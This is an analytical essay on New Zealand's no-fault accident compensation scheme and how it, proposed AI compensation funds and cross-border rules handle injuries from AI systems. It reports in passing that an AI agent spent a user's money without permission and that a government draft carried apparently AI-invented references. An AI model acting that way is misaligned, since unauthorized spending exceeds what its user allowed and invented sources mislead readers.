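Section 317 of the Act bars people from suing for damages arising directly or indirectly from an injury that the scheme covers. *Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, an English judgment about hip implants from a foreign manufacturer, quotes the section's opening words, "no person may bring proceedings independently of this Act".

Claimants cannot avoid the bar by relabelling their claims. In *Green v Matheson*, a patient sued on several grounds, including misrepresentation, after doctors included her in medical research without her knowledge. *The Common Law Response to the Accident Compensation Scheme* explains that the court struck out every claim for compensation because they all arose from the mishandling of her medical case. The bar also applies to people who never make an ACC claim and to people who have cover but receive no money, so someone whose weekly payments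 ACC has stopped cannot sue the person who caused the injury.

The scheme bars lawsuits only over injuries it covers, so a defendant may want the injured person to have cover. In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Allenby v H* (2012), a woman had become pregnant after a failed sterilization. ACC argued that she had no cover. The woman took no position, because she could either continue her lawsuit or claim from the scheme, depending on the result (Courts of New Zealand's *Allenby v H*). The surgeon needed her to have cover, and the court unanimously held that she did. An AI developer sued in New Zealand would have the same reason to argue that its user's injury is covered.

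### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The recent changes are mostly about how long people stay on the scheme. The public broadcaster RNZ (2026) reported that about 25,000 people, the highest number ever, had been receiving compensation for more than a year when the minister told ACC to reduce that number. MBIE's *External review of Accident Compensation Corporation* urged ACC to concentrate on managing claims and to pause projects that drew resources away from rehabilitation. ACC launched a "Turnaround Plan" in early 2026, and the minister says that people with sprains and similar injuries are now going back to work sooner (National Party, *Turnaround Plan a win for injured New Zealanders*, 2026).

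Some of those who left may simply have lost their payments. News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), which summarizes RNZ's reporting, cites 68,147 decisions to suspend payments in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 17,310 in 2021. ACC had no recorded reason for the ending of 45% of the more than 11,000 long-term claims that ended in the year to June 2026.

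ACC also uses AI to choose which claims to review. Since June, a tool built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet has read the medical notes and call transcripts of people with minor injuries and flagged payments that staff might suspend. An early version flagged about 80% of the files, mostly wrongly. With a later version, reviewers recommended suspension in 23.5% of cases, compared with 15% when they went through claims by hand. ACC says a case manager makes the decision. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, worries about people whose sprain hides an undiagnosed injury. Most of Forster's recently suspended clients had the decision overturned with medical evidence, but that could take months.

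Parliament also passed a law in March 2026 that may require people who receive welfare while they wait for ACC to repay some of it if ACC later accepts their claim and backdates its payments (RNZ (2026)). These policies could change again, since New Zealand held an election on 7 November and still had a caretaker government in late November.

### Where blame survives

The bar applies only to claims for compensation, so courts can still award exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. In 2001 a man on parole attacked Susan Couch at the club where she worked and killed three other people. She sued the state for negligently supervising him. The government's lawyer argued that the bar ruled out exemplary damages for negligence altogether, or that a claimant should at least have to prove conscious wrongdoing or recklessness (Courts of New Zealand, *Susan Couch v AG*, hearing transcript, 2009).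 In *Couch v Attorney-General (No 2)*, the Supreme Court rejected the first argument but largely accepted the second, holding that the defendant must have known of the risk and deliberately run it.

Few AI developers would meet that test. A firm might have to pay if its managers read the reports, understood the danger and released the model anyway, but not if it merely failed to notice a dangerous fault that it should have noticed.

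Prosecutors can still bring charges. A New Zealand court cannot convict a company of manslaughter as the main offender, but it can convict one under the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which protects the public as well as workers. The maximum fine is $1.5 million for exposing people to a risk of death or serious harm, and $3 million if the company was reckless. The company must have failed to do something reasonably practicable, so a pure accident is not an offence.

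Amendments to that law, which take effect on 1 April 2027, focus on risks of death and serious harm. Under them, a business that follows an approved code of practice for a risk can be confident that it has met its duty (LiveNews.co.nz's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026)). If New Zealand approved such a code for driverless taxis, operators that followed it would have a strong defence.

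Fault can also bring the victim more money after a conviction. The criminal court can order the offender to pay reparation for emotional harm and, since 2014, for the gap between ACC's payments and the victim's real loss. Someone who earned $1,500 a week and gets $1,200 from ACC could recover the other $300 in this way. After the 2019 eruption on Whakaari, a volcanic island popular with tourists, killed 22 people, a court ordered several companies to pay about $10 million in reparation. (The High Court later quashed the conviction of the landowners' company.)

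Patients can separately complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, and ACC must tell everyone who claims for a treatment injury about the Commissioner's role. Serious cases can reach a tribunal that can strike off a doctor. If such a case leads to a claim for damages and the patient has ACC cover, the tribunal that hears it can award only exemplary damages (Mondaq's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury*). These procedures can deal with the doctor and the hospital, but they hardly affect a developer that does not provide health care itself.

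### The pedestrian case

The scheme clearly covers the pedestrian's death in the driverless taxi case. The Act defines a motor vehicle injury as one that a person suffers "because of the movement of a motor vehicle", and the definition does not mention a driver. The pedestrian's family need not prove that the taxi was defective or that she was on a crossing. They get a funeral grant, survivors' grants and, if she was earning, weekly compensation. If she earned $1,500 a week, ACC would base its payments on $1,200. Her husband would get 60% of that, or $720, and each of two children would get 20%, or $240. If she was retired, the family would probably get only the grants.

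They cannot sue the operator or the developer over her death, even if one of them was careless, but they could sue for the value of her broken bicycle.

If her husband saw the collision and became mentally ill as a result, the scheme would not cover his illness unless he was at work, because he suffered no physical injury. He could sue instead, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Queenstown Lakes District Council v Palmer*, about a man who had watched his wife die in a rafting accident. But he would have to prove negligence, and he would lose because the collision was a pure accident. The scheme would still pay for his wife's death, since those payments don't depend on fault.

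### The missed-tumour case

New Zealand's leading case on a misread scan is the Court of Appeal's *Accident Compensation Corporation v AZ* (2023). A health professional had missed signs of spina bifida, a defect of the spine, on a 20-week pregnancy scan. The mother would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. Years later her daughter, AZ, claimed for her own injury. ACC refused because she already had the condition at the time of the scan and no treatment then could have cured it. AZ lost a review and an appeal to the District Court but won in the High Court.

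The Court of Appeal also found for her in December 2023. The judges held that reading the scan was treatment and that the error caused the condition AZ was born with, because a correct reading would have led to a termination. They also thought that courts should favour cover in marginal cases, because otherwise people in AZ's position might start suing doctors, which Parliament had meant to prevent. ACC (2023) announced the next day that it would work out how to implement the ruling. There appears to be no later Supreme Court decision.

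The patient with the tumour has a simpler case than AZ. As Justice Mallon pointed out in *AZ*, the Supreme Court had already accepted in *Allenby* that the scheme covers the physical effects of a cancer that spreads after a misdiagnosis. The disease came first, but the missed diagnosis causes the later suffering if prompt treatment would have prevented it. The patient doesn't have to work out whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was to blame. This is a great advantage over the English and Japanese rules, under which much of the argument would be about who was to blame.

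A patient whose treatment was delayed still has to prove that prompt treatment would more likely than not have avoided the extra harm. If her chance of survival was below half from the start, as in *Gregg v Scott*, she could not show that the delay decided whether she would survive, but she could claim for any further spread of the disease that it caused. It can be hard to separate the effects of delay from those of the disease. According to the law clerk Jamie Dierick, the Court of Appeal agreed in 2023 to hear a further appeal on that question from a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

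The scheme also retains an element of fault. In *Adlam*, a 2017 case about a birth injury, the Court of Appeal held that a patient cannot rely on hindsight alone to prove a "failure" to treat. Somebody must have departed from a proper standard, though not necessarily through negligence. The scan in *AZ* likewise showed something that the person reading it should have noticed. ACC could argue that nothing went wrong with the treatment if the model missed a tumour that no competent radiologist could have seen. But if a radiologist would have seen it, the model's excellent average performance should not matter.

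ACC might also argue that a miss is an "ordinary consequence" of using a model known to miss 8% of tumours. That argument seems weak to me because a miss is unusual for any one patient with a tumour, even though some misses are certain across the whole hospital.

### Software without a health professional

The Act ties treatment injury to registered health professionals, so cover depends on who was involved. Suppose a doctor orders a scan and the hospital's model reads it without anyone checking the result. The patient would probably have cover for a resulting injury, because she was still receiving treatment at a doctor's direction and both "diagnosis" and "tool" appear in the definition of treatment.

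Suppose someone photographs a mole with an app she downloaded herself. The app classifies the mole as harmless, but it is melanoma. She has no treatment injury, because no registered health professional was involved, and she has not had an accident, because the harm comes from disease. Since the scheme does not cover her, it does not bar her from suing the developer, though she would have to prove negligence. A developer therefore loses its protection from lawsuits if it sells the same model directly to patients rather than to hospitals.

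Bad advice from an app can also cause an accident in the legal sense. If an app identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible and someone eats it, the scheme should cover the poisoning, because the Act lists swallowing a fungus on a specific occasion as an accident. The scheme probably doesn't cover an illness caused by following an app's bad diet for six months.

### ACC's position on AI in health care

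ACC's *Working with AI in healthcare* (March 2026) sets out what ACC expects of people and organizations that treat its clients. They should make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment themselves, check what an AI tool produces, and tell patients that they are using one. They should also read about how the developer trained and tested the tool, and keep monitoring it, since an update may change it without their noticing. ACC does not approve AI tools, and the statement does not apply to developers.

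ACC's *FAQs for Working with AI in healthcare* states that the health provider remains legally and professionally accountable for harm, and that using AI does not transfer this accountability to the developer, the vendor or ACC. The scheme, not the doctor, pays compensation for covered injuries, and Todd (2016), in *Treatment Injury in New Zealand*, sees scope for suing a doctor only in rare cases outside the scheme. In practice the doctor risks a complaint, professional discipline or, in an extreme case, prosecution.

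ACC's requirement that providers verify AI outputs "at all times" is weak because, as ACC itself warns, people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. Radiologists save little time if they examine every scan as carefully as before, but if they don't, they may have to answer for the model's mistakes. The developer faces no comparable process in New Zealand. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although the doctor is insured against the financial cost. The rule does help patients, who are much more likely to have cover if a registered professional stays involved.

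### The chatbot case

The chatbot user has no cover. The illness did not follow from a physical injury, and a chatbot is not a "person" who could commit one of the listed offences. Using the chatbot at work would not change this, because months of conversation are not a sudden event. A registered psychologist's recommendation to use it would not either, because a purely mental injury is not a treatment injury.

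The user can therefore sue for negligence and would have to prove much the same things as in England. The user is worse off than an English claimant in one respect, because New Zealand has had little injury litigation since 1974, so its courts have fewer precedents to apply.

Consumer law may offer an easier route. Under the Consumer Guarantees Act, a consumer can claim foreseeable losses from the manufacturer of goods that are not of acceptable quality, without proving negligence. The Act counts computer software as goods. The developer would argue that an online chatbot is a service, for which the law generally requires only reasonable care and skill. If that is right, the user would still have to prove carelessness.

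The result could be worse for a user who also harms himself physically. ACC normally pays only for treatment after a deliberately self-inflicted injury, unless the injury results from a mental injury that the scheme already covers. The physical injury still appears to fall within the scheme, and the bar on suing applies even to people who receive no benefits. He might therefore be able to sue over the psychiatric illness but not over the more serious physical harm that followed. Parliament seems unlikely to have chosen this result deliberately; it wrote the rules before people could spend months talking to an AI system.

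### Harm other than personal injury

ACC compensates people for injuries, but AI systems can also damage reputations, careers, property and finances. The scheme does not cover these losses, and its bar on lawsuits does not stop people from suing over them.

| What happens | What ACC covers | What the person can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| A household robot starts a fire | The owner's burns | The damage to the house, from whoever was at fault |
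| A search summary falsely calls someone a fraudster | Nothing | Damages for defamation |
| A recruitment model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Nothing | A remedy under human rights law |
| An AI agent buys the wrong shares | Nothing | The loss, under contract, consumer or negligence law |

The robot fire can fall under both systems. The owner receives compensation for the burns without anyone asking whether the manufacturer was careless. But the owner's home insurer may sue the manufacturer to recover the cost of the house, and a court would then have to examine the robot's design, its test results and what the manufacturer knew.

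## Proposed compensation funds for AI harm and the incentive to be careful

New Zealand's scheme would pay for a burn from a household robot because it pays for nearly all burns. Several writers have proposed a narrower fund, only for people harmed by AI systems, and the South African government briefly did too. No country appears to run one. The proposals all aim to pay people without a long search for a culprit, and they all face the objection that a developer who never has to pay for an injury will spend less on preventing it.

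### Patients harmed by medical AI

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that accurate medical AI will make negligence claims harder to win. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has to use an AI system for diagnosing chest pain and believes it does better than the average cardiologist. The system estimates a 76% likelihood of one condition. The patient's history fits, so the doctor starts treatment, but the patient has a rarer condition that makes this treatment dangerous. Holm and colleagues think doctors who rely too heavily on such a system are usually not negligent. As these systems improve, fewer patients will suffer errors, but those who do will find it harder to prove that anyone was careless.

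Comparing AI systems with each other would not solve this. Suppose two systems each detect 97% of patients with a certain cancer. They work differently, so they will probably miss different patients, and missing a tumour that the other found does not make either a bad system. A second system's result can help a claimant prove causation, as in the Japanese inspection example, but it is weak evidence of fault.

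Under the proposal, a patient would have to show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful, but would not have to explain why the system erred or why the doctor followed it. The state, the designers and manufacturers of AI systems, or both would pay into the fund. Some lawsuits might still be allowed. The fund could take over a patient's claim and recover its money from a developer whose design had failed, and it might advise patients to sue when a doctor had clearly been negligent. Holm and colleagues leave these details open and limit the argument to AI that advises health professionals, which excludes surgical robots and apps that patients use themselves.

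The word "unexpected" raises the same difficulty as "ordinary consequence" in New Zealand's law, because a hospital knows that its model will miss some tumours. The patient in the missed-tumour case would still have to show what difference the delay made. Holm and colleagues concede that something like causation remains, but they make claiming in New Zealand sound easier than it is when they say that patients need not show a causal link.

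A fund for AI errors alone would also treat similar patients differently. If a doctor working without AI misses a tumour, the patient has to prove negligence, but if an AI model misses it, the patient can claim from the fund. Woodhouse complained about this kind of lottery in 1967. Holm and colleagues hope that an AI fund would grow into a scheme for all medical injuries as AI spreads, which would remove the unfairness. The wider scheme would cost far more, though, and they acknowledge that cost usually stops no-fault proposals.

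### A state fund for regulatory trials

Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) proposed a publicly funded compensation scheme for harm from regulatory sandboxes. Sandboxes are supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that firms can test new technology. The firms usually remain liable for any harm, and Utah's programme expressly excludes state liability.

Tran argues that the trials make negligence harder to prove. Claimants often show carelessness by pointing to a broken safety rule, which they cannot do if the regulator has suspended the rule. The state also designs and supervises the trial, so it should share the cost when somebody gets hurt. A claimant would have to prove that the AI system caused the harm, but not that anybody was at fault or that the system was defective. Strict liability would continue alongside the fund.

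The model for these funds is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States. Lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus had driven out manufacturers, and by 1984 only one American producer was left. Congress created the programme two years later. Claimants file a petition against the government in a federal court. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants have to prove causation. Someone who rejects the award can still sue the manufacturer, although in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled out claims about a vaccine's design.

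The vaccine compensation program is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Its injury table draws on evidence from many millions of doses of a few stable products, and an experimental AI system has no such record. Congress was also responding to manufacturers that had already left the market, whereas Tran admits there is no clear evidence yet that liability rules have held back AI.

Tran also cites harms such as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy to show that payments by individual firms are not enough. A fund that requires each claimant to prove causation would do little about most of these harms. A voter, for example, can hardly show how a large number of false news stories harmed them personally.

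### The "net" for AI agents

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is about harm caused by AI agents, which can act for a user with little supervision. In February 2025, one such agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. In the title, the "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in return for safety measures such as outside audits, and the "net" is a no-fault fund.

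A claimant would only have to show harm of a kind on the fund's list. Haykel suggests including business disruption and financial loss from unauthorized transactions, neither of which New Zealand's scheme covers. The suggested precedents, both funded by industry, are the vaccine programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion, and the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible for the spill.

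Haykel acknowledges three difficulties. Nobody has enough data on AI agents' failures to set contributions sensibly. Firms may take less care if a common fund pays for their mistakes. And if membership is voluntary, the safest firms may leave. Suppose a fund has two members, one causing $12 million of harm a year and the other $20 million, and they split the cost equally, paying $16 million each. The safer firm would save $4 million a year by leaving and paying for its own harm, and the fund would then have to charge the remaining member $20 million.

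Haykel suggests addressing these problems with a federal incident-reporting system and small pilot schemes, such as one for unauthorized payments above a minimum amount. People might also keep some version of the right to sue. Several American states with no-fault motor insurance, for instance, let people sue if their injuries are serious enough. Haykel does not choose a particular version.

A list of covered harms works well for payments because a bank statement proves both the loss and its size, but such a list would work much less well for psychiatric injury.

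### South Africa's superfund

On 10 April, the South African government (2026) published a draft national AI policy that proposed an "AI Insurance Superfund" for people and organizations harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine. The Daily Maverick (2026) pointed out that the draft gave little idea of how the fund's accounts would work.

The draft took the country's Road Accident Fund as its model, which is an odd choice. A fuel levy finances that fund, but claimants generally still have to prove that a driver was negligent. If an AI fund copied this rule, claimants would have to prove negligence, even though the fund was supposed to remove that requirement.

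On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The references appear to have been AI hallucinations, and the formal withdrawal followed on 12 June (ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026)). The new draft may not include the superfund. It should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and open for public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

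| Proposal | Who pays in | Which harms qualify | What the claimant must prove | Whether the right to sue survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm and colleagues | The state, AI designers and manufacturers, or both | Injury from AI that advises health professionals | An unexpected and harmful outcome | Possibly in part; the fund could take over claims against developers |
| Tran | The public | Harm from AI in a regulatory sandbox | That the AI system caused the harm | Yes, under strict liability |
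| Haykel | Industry, in the suggested precedents | Listed kinds of harm by AI agents | Harm of a listed kind | Depends on the version |
| South African government | Not stated | Harm from AI when liability is hard to determine | Not stated | Not stated |

The patient in the missed-tumour case fits the plan for medical AI well. The pedestrian's family could use Tran's fund only if the taxi was part of a sandbox trial. The South African wording might exclude them, since liability is not hard to determine when everyone agrees that nobody was careless. The chatbot user again does worst, because the medical proposal leaves out systems that people use directly and the user would have trouble proving causation to any fund.

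### Which rules reward a precaution

Suppose a developer can test its model on a wider range of scans for $4 million a year. This would cut the expected harm to patients from $20 million to $12 million, preventing $8 million of harm for half that amount. But a court looking at one injury several years later could not tell whether the developer had done the extra testing.

Under negligence, the claimant has to prove that the developer skipped the extra testing. Nobody can, so claims fail and the developer saves $4 million by skipping it. Courts might sometimes guess, and blame the developer in a fraction *p* of cases whether or not it did the testing. Testing would then save the developer $8 million × *p* in damages, which exceeds the $4 million cost only if *p* is more than one half. That is unlikely when claimants bear the burden of proof.

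Strict liability works much better. If every injured patient claims and wins, the developer pays $20 million without the precaution and $16 million with it, including the cost of testing. If only 40% do, the developer pays $8 million without the precaution and $8.8 million with it, so it skips the testing. A rate that low is quite possible for late diagnoses, because many patients never learn of the error and others cannot prove a defect.

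A flat levy is the same whatever the developer does, so the precaution simply adds $4 million to its costs. Alternatively, the levy could pass on a share *s* of the harm that the developer's own system causes, with other money covering the rest. The developer then compares 20*s* with 12*s* + 4, in millions of dollars. It takes the precaution only if

8*s* > 4, so *s* > 1/2.

| Rule | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Does the developer take it? |
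|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if no claimant can prove fault | $0 | $4 million | No |
| Strict liability, if every victim is paid | $20 million | $16 million | Yes |
| Flat levy of $15 million | $15 million | $19 million | No |
| Levy of 40% of the harm | $8 million | $8.8 million | No |
| Levy of 75% of the harm | $15 million | $13 million | Yes |

A developer that skips the testing pays $15 million under both the flat levy and the 75% levy. Doing the testing lowers only the 75% levy, to $9 million.

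Sharing costs equally among members of a fund is hardly better than a flat levy. If ten developers share the cost, the precaution saves the fund $8 million but lowers the developer's own contribution by only $0.8 million, so *s* is one tenth. The vaccine programme rewards manufacturers even less for being careful, because a fixed tax on each dose finances it, whatever the manufacturer's safety record. Vaccines must go through strict licensing to keep them safe, but most chatbots face nothing comparable, so a fund that copied the vaccine programme's finances without its regulator would leave a large gap in safety oversight.

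The threshold of one half comes from the numbers in the example. In general, a precaution saves the developer money only if *s* exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents. A precaution that cost $7 million and prevented $8 million of harm would need a share above seven eighths, so only a levy that passes on all the harm gives the developer a financial reason to take every worthwhile precaution. But such a levy gives the developer no insurance. If the $20 million a year is an average that comes from one $200 million accident in ten years, a small firm could not survive the bill. The fund could spread the bill over several years, though a firm that expects to close or be sold before the payments end would care less about it.

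Missing claims also make the threshold harder to reach. If only 60% of injured patients apply to the fund, their claims cover only 60% of the harm, and the fund would have to charge more than five sixths of that amount to reach the same threshold.

The fund's administrators also have to know which system caused which injury. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) examines AI that acts as a doctor and concludes that the best liability rule depends on what the medical record shows. If the record separates the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from patients' failure to follow instructions, liability for the AI's errors can work as theory predicts. With a cruder record, making the AI's owner pay may also protect patients from the consequences of ignoring advice, and there may be no ideal rule. Chan adds that developers can design the record as well as the recommendations.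 The fund's administrators, not the developers, should therefore decide what has to be logged.

Holm and colleagues would let the fund pursue a developer over a failure in design. If the fund had to prove carelessness, it would face the same lack of evidence as the patient in the example, and the developer would still skip the testing. The oil spill fund has an easier task, since American law makes the party responsible for a spill liable without proof of negligence. Tran answers the worry about care by separating compensation from deterrence, so that public money pays the victim and other rules discipline the firm. This is sound in principle, but Tran also presents the fund as relief for small firms that cannot afford liability. Firms would get much relief only if victims took the fund's money and stopped suing, and the firms would then lose much of their reason to be careful.

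A levy on AI alone, like strict liability for AI alone, could make a model cost a hospital more than the doctors it replaces, even if the model is safer. A fund for all medical injuries could avoid this by charging for doctors' errors as well.

### Evidence from road accidents

The example assumes that people respond to what an accident costs them. Economists have tested this mostly on drivers, and their results conflict.

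Sixteen American states restricted lawsuits over road injuries between 1971 and 1976. Elisabeth Landes compared states and estimated in 1982 that the restrictions had raised fatal accidents by 2% to 15%, with the largest increases where they were tightest. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found no increase. In 2001, David Loughran, at the research institute RAND, also found no significant effect. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia used data on all the states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated an increase in deaths of about 6% in a 2003 working paper. States chose whether to adopt no-fault laws and differed in many other ways, so small changes in method can change the results.

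The evidence from New Zealand is just as divided. Craig Brown found in 1985 that road deaths had not risen after the scheme began. But the oil crisis and a lower speed limit came at almost the same time, and either could have hidden an increase. In a 1989 study, Ian McEwin compared New Zealand and the Australian states and territories and estimated that road deaths were about 16% higher where no-fault schemes had replaced lawsuits altogether. Only New Zealand and Australia's Northern Territory had done that, so the estimate depends heavily on what else affected road deaths in those two places.

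Quebec's experience is more useful for designing a levy, because it shows that a no-fault scheme can reward careful behaviour through its prices. In 1978 the province abolished lawsuits over road injuries and replaced them with a public insurer that charged drivers the same premium regardless of their record. Marc Gaudry estimated that deaths rose by about 7%, and attributed the increase largely to the flat premiums and to compulsory insurance, which brought more high-risk drivers onto the road. In 1992 the insurer began to charge more to drivers with penalty points. Georges Dionne and colleagues found that this cut traffic violations by about 15%, even though people still could not sue.

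Workers' compensation supports the same conclusion. American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and larger firms' premiums depend on their own accident records. Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work would be between a fifth and a third higher without the system. Their estimate comes from a statistical model rather than an experiment.

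Studies of drivers could understate how much removing liability would affect AI developers. A careless driver may die in the crash, and most drivers are insured anyway, so removing the threat of a lawsuit changes their incentives only a little. An AI developer is not physically at risk in the accident, so money probably matters more to its decisions.

### Evidence from medicine

In *A no-fault approach to medical error*, Andrew (2025) cites research on both sides of the debate about New Zealand's no-fault scheme. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that after some American states capped damages for medical negligence, several kinds of non-fatal harm to hospital patients became more common relative to other states. Wallis (2017) found no evidence that patients are less safe in New Zealand than in countries where they can sue, but this does not prove that they are equally safe. Caps also differ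 from a no-fault scheme because they reduce what a hospital pays without adding a levy or anything else to replace the lost incentive to be careful.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a closer test in the American military. Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated in the same hospitals could. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of military hospitals, which sent patients to civilian ones where everybody could sue. They reported in 2019 that immunity cut spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that fear of lawsuits mainly produced extra tests and treatment. But the doctors were salaried and under military discipline, and the study measured what they did for patients, not how much a company spent on testing a product.

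Sweden has had no-fault insurance for patients since 1975, and Finland, Norway and Denmark followed. There seems to be no good study of how the quality of care changed when any of these schemes began. The available figures come from reviews of hospital records. In countries with no-fault compensation, reviewers found harm from treatment in 12.9% of admissions in New Zealand, 12.3% in Sweden and 9% in Denmark. In countries that rely on negligence claims, they found it in 16.6% in Australia, 10.8% in England and 7.5% in Canada. The two ranges overlap, so there is no obvious sign that no-fault compensation makes care less safe. It could still have a moderate effect that these figures don't reveal, because the reviewers used different definitions and worked in different years, and the English and Danish studies looked at only about a thousand admissions each.

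The Nordic schemes also depart less from fault than New Zealand's does. Sweden mostly compensates injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided, and patients can still sue, although few do.

Doctors in all these countries also answer to complaints and disciplinary bodies. If these bodies keep doctors careful, the medical evidence gives little reason to expect that developers, over whom they mostly have no power, would be careful under a compensation fund. A fund for AI would need either a regulator with similar powers or a levy that rises with the harm each developer causes.

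### Holding a wrongdoer to account

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects to treating tort law as a tool for preventing accidents and spreading their cost. Sie relies on civil recourse theory, which the American legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky developed. On this theory, tort law gives the victim of a wrong the power to hold the wrongdoer to account. A wrong is the breach of a duty that the defendant owed to that particular victim, so even a serious injury is not enough by itself.

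On this theory, the victim of a pure accident has no claim in tort. If the doctor, the hospital and the developer in the missed-tumour case all met their duties to the patient, nobody has wronged her and she has nobody to hold to account. Sie accepts that this seems harsh. Sie opposes strict enterprise liability, which would make companies pay without any breach of duty, but proposes a no-fault fund for patients harmed by medical AI, modelled on the vaccine programme. The theory therefore does not rule out paying victims of pure accidents, provided that the money does not come from a tort claim.

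Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, takes the opposite view of what tort law is for. Under Logue's proposal, manufacturers and firms that deploy AI would pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, regardless of fault. Logue argues that these firms can avoid accidents most cheaply and will respond to the cost, while consumers will not, partly because of cognitive biases. In the example of the $4 million precaution, the firm would do the testing under this rule but not under negligence.

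Strict liability is also hard to dismiss as foreign to tort law, because French keepers have paid for blameless accidents for more than a century. Goldberg and Zipursky can reply that injuring someone with a defective product is itself a wrong, even if the manufacturer was careful. That explains much of product liability, but it does not cover a patient whose scan went through an excellent model with no defect, and Sie wants a fund for such patients.

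The theory is a stronger objection to a fund that takes away wronged people's right to sue. New Zealand's statutory bar does this, since it applies to victims of carelessness as well as victims of pure accidents. A milder version of the objection applies to Holm and colleagues' idea of transferring the patient's claim to the fund. The developer might still have to pay, but the patient would no longer decide whether to pursue the claim.

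One reply is that this right is often of little use in practice. A developer that skips the extra testing in the example may well have wronged its patients, but none of them can prove it, so they lose in court even though civil recourse theory gives them a claim in principle. A fund would at least pay for their treatment. Like a motor insurer, it might also find a pattern across many similar claims, which the law could require it to publish.

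Another reply is to let people choose between the fund and the courts. The vaccine programme lets claimants turn down an award and sue, within limits. If an AI fund did the same, a patient who mainly needs money could take the award, and one who wants a public answer, as the families of flight 447 did, could go to court. This would make the fund cost more to run, and developers would be less certain about what they owe, but it would not force anyone to give up a claim against a wrongdoer in exchange for payment.

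## Which country's rules apply when the harm crosses a border

A driving system written and updated in California can kill people in Auckland, Tokyo and Paris. Each family must find out whether a court at home can hear a claim against a Californian company, which country's law that court would apply, and whether they could collect on a judgment. Lawyers call these questions jurisdiction, governing law and enforcement. The answers can involve different countries. An English judge can decide a claim under French law, for example, and a family can win at home against a company that has no assets there.

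### The rules in Japan, the European Union and New Zealand

According to METI, Japanese courts can hear a claim against an overseas AI firm that does business in Japan, even if it has no office there. Offering a service in Japanese is important evidence of doing business there. The courts can also hear a claim over an injury that happened in Japan, even if the firm did all its programming abroad, unless the firm could not normally have foreseen an injury there. If the parties agreed to arbitration and the defendant insists on it, the court will dismiss the case. Arbitration clauses matter more to a chatbot user, who has accepted terms of service, than to a pedestrian, who has no contract with the firm. METI adds that consumer protection law may limit clauses that subject a consumer to a foreign court or foreign law.

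Japanese courts normally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. For defamation, they apply the law of the place where the victim lives. Even when foreign law governs, the claimant cannot recover for something that Japanese law does not treat as a tort, or get a remedy that it does not recognize. Japanese courts enforce final foreign judgments that are compatible with Japanese public policy. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment.

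In the European Union, a regulation known as Rome II has determined the governing law for most torts since January 2009. Under Article 4, it is the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the careless act took place. If the claimant and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. Article 5 has a separate test for defective products. The court goes down this list and stops at the first country that fits:

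1. the country where both the claimant and the defendant live,
2. the country where the injured person lived, if the product was marketed there,
3. the country where the injured person acquired the product, if it was marketed there,
4. the country where the damage occurred, if the product was marketed there.

If the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the sale of such a product in the country chosen under points 2 to 4, the law of its own country applies. Under both articles, a court can also apply the law of another country if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country.

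Under Rome II, courts in different countries can still run a case differently. *CPR applies even where foreign law applies under Rome II* (Bevan, 2014) describes the claim of an English motorcyclist whom a French driver seriously injured in France. The case was in England, but French law governed liability and damages. The driver's insurer wanted a single expert, as on the Continent. According to New Law Journal's *Conflict of laws* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that English rules of evidence applied and that an English judge need not award the same sum as a French court would. Damages for the same injury can therefore differ between two countries, even under the same law.

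New Zealand's Parliament modernized its rules in the *Private International Law (Choice of Law in Tort) Act 2017*. Before then, a claim over a foreign tort generally had to succeed under both New Zealand law and the foreign law. Britain, Australia and Canada had already abandoned that requirement (Wass, *New Zealand reforms choice of law in tort*, 2017). The law of the country where the person was when injured now governs personal injury claims, unless another country's law is "substantially more appropriate". New Zealand bars most injury claims, but the parliamentary committee that added this rule explained that some can still arise (report on the New Zealand Legislation site, 2017).

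The New Zealand Act counts mental injury as personal injury, so the rule would apply to the chatbot case. The rule works well for a collision, which happens in one place at one moment, but is harder to apply to someone who became ill over six months of conversations, with three months spent in Auckland and three in Sydney.

### The hip implants in the English courts

The best test of a no-fault scheme against a foreign manufacturer involves artificial hips. Between 2006 and 2009, 38 New Zealanders received implants made in England by DePuy, the defendant in the English case about hips that failed early. DePuy recalled the implants in 2010, and patients needed further surgery to replace them. The patients who sued said the implants had deteriorated and released cobalt and chromium into their bodies. New Zealand's no-fault scheme covered the patients for treatment injury.

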